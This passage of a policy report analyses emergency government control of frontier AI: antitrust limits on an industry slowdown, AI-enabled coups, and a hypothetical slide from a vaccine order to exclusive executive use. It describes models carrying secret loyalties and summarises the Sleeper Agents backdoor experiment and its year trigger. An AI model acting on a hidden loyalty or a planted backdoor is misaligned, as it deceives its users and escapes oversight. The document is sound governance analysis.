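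Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours an explicitly temporary, government-led project run jointly by several democracies. A fixed end date would suit a pandemic project particularly well, because researchers could state in advance which medical work they needed to finish. Foreign partners could object if the project moved on to other work. But negotiating a joint project would take time, and every partner with a copy of the model would be another target for thieves.

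### Could rival companies agree to slow down?

Developers that fear a race could also agree among themselves to slow down, without a state takeover, but such an agreement might break antitrust law. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for companies to slow AI development together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

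Huamani explains that the plaintiffs object to a private agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The companies could reply that praising a rival's essay is not the same as making an agreement.

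If there was an agreement, it might be unlawful even if its purpose was good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. A court might be more willing to accept an agreement about specific safety tests than a general promise to develop AI more slowly.

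Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the DPA, which gives members a defence against antitrust claims, could provide much of what Amodei wanted.

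For an agreement under section 708, the government would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes, and the agreement would have to help provide for that defence. After an AI-assisted attack, a pause to prevent another one would meet these requirements fairly well. In the countermeasure case, companies could more easily justify sharing computers than slowing all their research. A general slowdown to prevent loss of control would be harder to defend, though officials might connect it to protecting critical infrastructure. No court has decided whether section 708 covers an agreement whose main purpose is to reduce production.

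Timing would be another difficulty. Past agreements have taken a long time to reach, so an AI agreement would be useful after an attack only if it already existed and included a plan that officials could activate within days. The plan could specify which training runs would stop, who would check that they had stopped, and what evidence would allow them to restart.

Even a lawful agreement could not protect the companies for what they did in September. It would not bind a developer that refused to join, or provide a defence under European competition law. Chinese companies would probably stay outside, and Tom's Hardware quotes China Daily's complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". A sceptical administration could also refuse to sponsor the agreement. If the government instead ordered each company to stop, the companies would have less to fear from antitrust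 law, because they would be obeying an order rather than agreeing among themselves.

### The six degrees compared

The best evidence about safety comes from restriction, because the US government has used it on frontier models, but that evidence is a single disputed case. Judgements about heavier control depend mostly on argument and on comparisons with nuclear technology.

| Degree of control | Likely effect on safety | Basis for the judgement |
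|---|---|---|
| Duties to report | Probably good, if officials can understand the reports and keep them secret | Mostly argument; nuclear inspection is a partial precedent |
| Priority | Small; government work could delay a developer's own safety tests | Argument |
| Allocation | Mixed; it can slow a dangerous training run, but may also take computers from safety research | Arithmetic for the delay, argument for the rest |
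| Restriction | Good if officials identify the right model; poor if users move to an equally capable open one | Some evidence: the June 2026 order led to a new safeguard and promises of more testing, but experts disputed the original danger |
| Direction | Good if officials order better safeguards, bad if they remove them without secure access | Evidence from the Pentagon dispute that officials may want fewer limits; argument about the effect |
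| Ownership | Very uncertain; it could improve security and make pauses easier, but might intensify an international race and remove outside checks | Argument, with mixed evidence from nuclear history |

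## What state control would mean for the concentration of power

State control of AI would threaten democracy most if a president gained sole use of the best models. An emergency order for medical research could lead to this through a series of steps that each seem reasonable at the time. But private control concentrates power too. If governments left frontier developers alone, a few executives and large shareholders could make decisions for everyone else, and voters could not remove them.

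### Who could hold the power

Power is concentrated when a small group can make decisions that bind many people, and nobody else can refuse, reverse the decisions or remove the group. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's comparison of one AI project with several, emphasises the lack of checks in her forum post *New 80k problem profile*, which is about AI that would let a few people amass "huge amounts of unchecked power". In *Extreme power concentration*, she acknowledges that power is already very unequal, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

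After a pandemic, the president and officials who answer to the president might control the best AI directly. A developer might instead stay private but run its models for the president's purposes in return for contracts or protection from rivals. Or the developers might keep control, with the state as one customer among many.

The president commands police and soldiers, and companies do not. But the Constitution limits what the government may do to people's speech and privacy, and those limits mostly do not apply to private companies. A developer working for the president could be harder to hold to account than either the government or a company acting on its own. It would have the state's protection, but the public could not request its internal records, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies. A court might treat a company that acted on official orders as part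 of the government, but someone would first have to find out about the orders.

AI companies left free of state control would not need to overthrow a government to concentrate power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. Private owners have already made decisions of this kind. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

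### The argument about coups

Hadshar also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. It is the fullest account of how AI could help someone seize power, whether a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI company. It starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies, and the public to comply.

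In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but people did not cooperate. Parliamentary staff barricaded the doors, and many soldiers were reluctant to use force. Within three hours, 190 legislators had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law.

The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose each person has a 3% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. If 100 people have to cooperate, the chance that nobody refuses is about 5% (0.97^100). If only five are needed, it is about 86% (0.97^5). People do not decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others to refuse and one arrest can frighten others into cooperating, but a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer of them a chance to stop it.

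The next step in the argument is that AI could replace many of these people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with systems that surpass human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, public administration and cyberattack. A leader with such systems could do without the analysts, officials and eventually some of the soldiers who might have refused. The last step is that very few people might control the best systems, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could move far ahead of the others.

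A leader could demand AI that follows his or her instructions even when a human official would refuse on legal grounds. The people who received that demand would at least know about it, whereas a secret loyalty would be much harder to notice. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users and the law but covertly serves one person or group. Someone with control over training could build in this loyalty, and the model might pass it on if it later helped to train its successors.

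An experiment at Anthropic suggests that tests could miss such a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment does not show that developers are hiding instructions in their models.

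Exclusive access means only a small group can use the most capable systems, or can use them without safeguards. It matters even if the model has no hidden loyalty, because the group's opponents have nothing comparable. If courts, legislators, journalists and rival companies had systems almost as good, they could use them to find security flaws, check official claims and detect a plot.

The argument is weakest on physical force. A president who lost the army's support would still need people to guard buildings, run power stations and repair data centres, and robots cannot yet do most of this work. AI would be of limited use to a leader whom the public and the armed forces openly opposed. It would help more with a gradual takeover, in which the leader appears to act legally and needs surveillance, persuasion and obedient administration more than troops.

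### What a pandemic would add

A pandemic would give a leader lawful reasons to issue unusual commands, and people are more likely to obey an order that seems legal. In March 2020 Israel's cabinet let the domestic security service, Shin Bet, track infected people with phone data it had previously used against terrorism. The Supreme Court ruled in April that the tracking could not continue without a law. Parliament then passed one, and in March 2021 the court limited the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with contact tracers. Restraining the government took the court a year, and the judges could act only because the programme was public.

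Secrecy would make this kind of check much harder. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the White House had told American health officials to treat top-level meetings on the virus as classified, which shut out experts without security clearances. Much of the response was still public, including the advisers' debate on Pfizer's vaccine. An AI-assisted attack would justify more secrecy, since investigators would not want to reveal how the attacker had used a model.

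Many democracies also restricted assembly, and their courts often intervened. Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a ban on a protest in Giessen in April 2020, and France's highest administrative court suspended a general ban on demonstrations that June. In the United States, millions protested the police killing of George Floyd while the virus was still spreading.

Elections proved fairly resilient. Britain postponed its May 2020 local elections for a year, and New Zealand delayed its general election by four weeks. South Korea held a national election in April 2020 with its highest turnout in a parliamentary vote since 1992. In July 2020, President Trump suggested delaying the US election, but Congress sets the date by law, and leaders of his party rejected the idea.

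Public consent faded quickly in some places. Trump's approval rating in Gallup's polls fell from 49% in March 2020 to 39% by early June, and many states later cut back their governors' emergency powers. A leader who relied on public support would have only a few months to act, unless the outbreak or the fear of another attack continued.

COVID-19 gives little reason to think that closed streets or a postponed vote would by themselves allow someone to seize power in a stable democracy. These measures are public, so opponents can organise against them. A government could much more easily hide how it uses an AI model on a classified server. The secrecy and lawful access to the model that a pandemic would add therefore seem more important than the public measures.

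### From a vaccine order to exclusive access

Suppose a new respiratory virus is killing thousands of Americans a day. In the first week, the health secretary works with the Commerce Department to place a rated order for a developer's best model and enough computing time for vaccine research. The company agrees at once. The contracting officer is best placed to keep government control from widening later, by specifying what the model is for, where it will run and when access will end.

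In the third week, government virologists complain that the model refuses to answer their questions. The CDC had a similar problem in 2025 with an ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record suggested the CDC was unhappy with the result. In the hypothetical case, the developer supplies a version with fewer safeguards. Officials ask to run it on their own classified machines because the work involves drug companies' confidential data.

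If the government had a separate copy of the model, the developer could no longer see how officials used it. A court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its contract. A monitoring tool in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The developer's chief executive could refuse to supply a separate copy and instead offer a secure service on the company's own machines. The Commerce Department's model testers could also object to a separate copy, but they cannot block it.

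In the second month, unrest breaks out at vaccination sites, and a White House task force takes over the model. The task force first asks the model where people are likely to break quarantine, then who is organising protests against the quarantine. On paper, the work is still pandemic response. The health department's lawyers could refuse to approve it, the department's inspector general could investigate, and a congressional committee could demand the records.

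Inspectors general, courts and whistleblowers might each fail to check a government that controls frontier AI. In April 2020 President Trump removed Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, about a week after fellow inspectors had chosen him to lead oversight of pandemic spending. Courts might not hear a case brought by people under surveillance, because in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from people who could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. An employee might be the only person who both knew about an abuse and objected to it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting a representative pursue a dissenting employee's complaint without revealing the employee's name, and extending legal protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

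In the fourth month, intelligence officials say that another developer's model may have helped create the virus. The Commerce Department sends letters restricting every company's newest models, and the government uses allocation orders to take over the largest data centres. This stops frontier training outside the government and leaves the executive branch as the only user of the most capable AI. The other developers could sue, a judge could suspend the orders, and Congress could cut off funding or refuse to renew the DPA.

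By the seventh month, the president has moved the model to a small White House office and told engineers to retrain it to follow the office's instructions. The office uses it to look for disloyal officials and to do the work of those who resign. As an election approaches, the president claims that voting would spread the disease. The engineers could refuse to retrain the model, and military officers could refuse unlawful orders. State officials, who run American elections, could hold the vote anyway, and the Constitution ends the president's term on 20 January regardless of the outbreak. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any government AGI project to plan in advance for an internal power grab like this.

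Most emergencies would probably end with the virologists' request for a less restricted model. The early stages resemble past events, while the last requires a president willing to break the law and AI that can replace much of a staff. The best time to intervene is probably before the model moves onto government machines, because until then the company, its employees and outside testers can see how officials use it.

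Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives mixed evidence on how well people outside the executive could resist it. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company. The California court that ruled for Anthropic also found that the government should have given it a hearing first, but the ruling came six months after the president's ban. The Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial risk to "a single private company" against judges interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

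A judge could easily reason the same way about a pandemic. In September the Washington court also accepted that the government could act first and hear the company's objections later, because the government needed to move quickly. One ruling in the company's favour may not end the dispute either. After a judge ruled against the label, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said it still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had some legal basis, since the designation under the other law remained in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and it was still pending in November.

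### The case for public control

Many people think private control is the bigger danger. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) treats ownership of AI as a question of sovereignty and says the public must win that sovereignty from the "oligarchs" who own the companies. Ackerman complains that outsiders cannot see inside the developers, so they cannot tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or sales talk. He wants the government to take the companies without paying and sees the Defense Production Act as "the lever of victory". However, the Act no longer allows requisition and the Constitution requires compensation, so his plan would need much more than a presidential order.

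Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests that a public owner could align models with democratic values instead of profit, refuse advertisers' money and limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that justice requires public ownership because developers built AI from humanity's collective work. According to Futurism, even Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely.

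Elected governments have advantages that company boards lack. Voters can remove a president, legislators can question officials in public, and courts can enforce constitutional rights against the state. Emergency powers could also reduce the concentration of power in private hands. If one developer had a model far ahead of the rest, the government could use rated orders to get access for hospitals and universities, or broker an agreement to share the model with competitors, as it did when it brought in Merck to make a rival's vaccine.

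Critics from very different positions doubt that state ownership would spread power. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that companies designed AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. Roytburg's *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (2026) reports similar alarm from the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, who has an obvious interest in private ownership.

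The disagreement depends largely on what "public" means in practice. Officials control the shares that belong to the public, and in an emergency most of those officials answer to the president. Voters can remove a president only every four years, while an emergency order takes effect within hours and may be secret. The case for elected control therefore supports public rules made by a legislature, and wider access to AI, much better than it supports exclusive use by the executive. It is also a good reason to keep checks on private owners, because competition may not restrain a company that is far ahead of its rivals.

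### Safeguards and their cost in an emergency

The simplest protection against a vaccine order becoming permanent is a fixed expiry date. An order might lapse after 60 days unless Congress renewed it, which would force officials to explain themselves before the fourth month of the hypothetical case. But access could then end at the peak of the outbreak because legislators were ill or deadlocked. Congress could reduce this risk by preparing to vote remotely. In May 2020 the House began letting absent members vote by proxy, but the Senate never did. An expiry date would also do little about a copy of the weights already on a government server.

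Limiting a medical model to specific purposes would make it harder for a task force to use it against protesters. Such limits need enforcement. In 2021, police investigating a death in the German city of Mainz obtained restaurant customers' contact-tracing data, although the law reserved it for health officials. In an emergency, narrow limits would also delay useful work that nobody had foreseen, such as predicting an oxygen shortage. The order could list medical research, hospital planning and medical supply as permitted uses, and require a judge's approval for anything involving law enforcement or politics.

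Audited logs would help show whether officials had respected those limits. The risk scores in the government's version of Claude show that recording prompts is technically possible, but the logs would be a weak check on the executive if no one else could read them. GAO, which works for Congress, could receive a copy, and an independent reviewer could check a sample each week. This would take time from scarce technical staff. The logs would also contain patients' data and dangerous biological information that an attacker could steal, so the reviewers would need security clearances and their own protected systems.

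Keeping several developers independent would make it harder for the executive, or a single company, to gain exclusive access to frontier AI. It would also duplicate some effort and create more places from which a thief could steal a model. Competition also makes it easier for the government to replace a developer that refuses an order. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. One company's refusal can therefore block an unlawful demand only if the others refuse it too.

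Congress and the courts could also use the best models to check the executive's claims and examine its logs. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government. An executive agency made that arrangement, so the legislature and the courts would be safer with their own contracts and budgets. Their use would take little computing time from vaccine research, but every extra account with fewer safeguards would add to the risk of misuse. Legislators and judges do not usually need unrestricted answers about viruses, so most could use a safer version.

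A model that refuses unlawful orders, such as orders to surveil protesters or search for disloyal officials, could restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces people who might have refused. However, the model could misjudge the law or block urgent research, and hours of delay matter when a hospital is running out of drugs. A government with the weights could also retrain the model to comply. The safeguard is therefore strongest while the developer still hosts the model, and most useful if refused requests go to a human lawyer for quick review.

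American law currently discourages developers from building refusals into their models. In the Washington ruling, the refusals trained into Claude counted against Anthropic even though the judges had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat reported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Under this ruling, a developer could lose its defence contracts for training a model to refuse to spy on protesters. Congress could remove that penalty by requiring such refusals in every government AI contract, so that the rule came from elected legislators instead of the developer.
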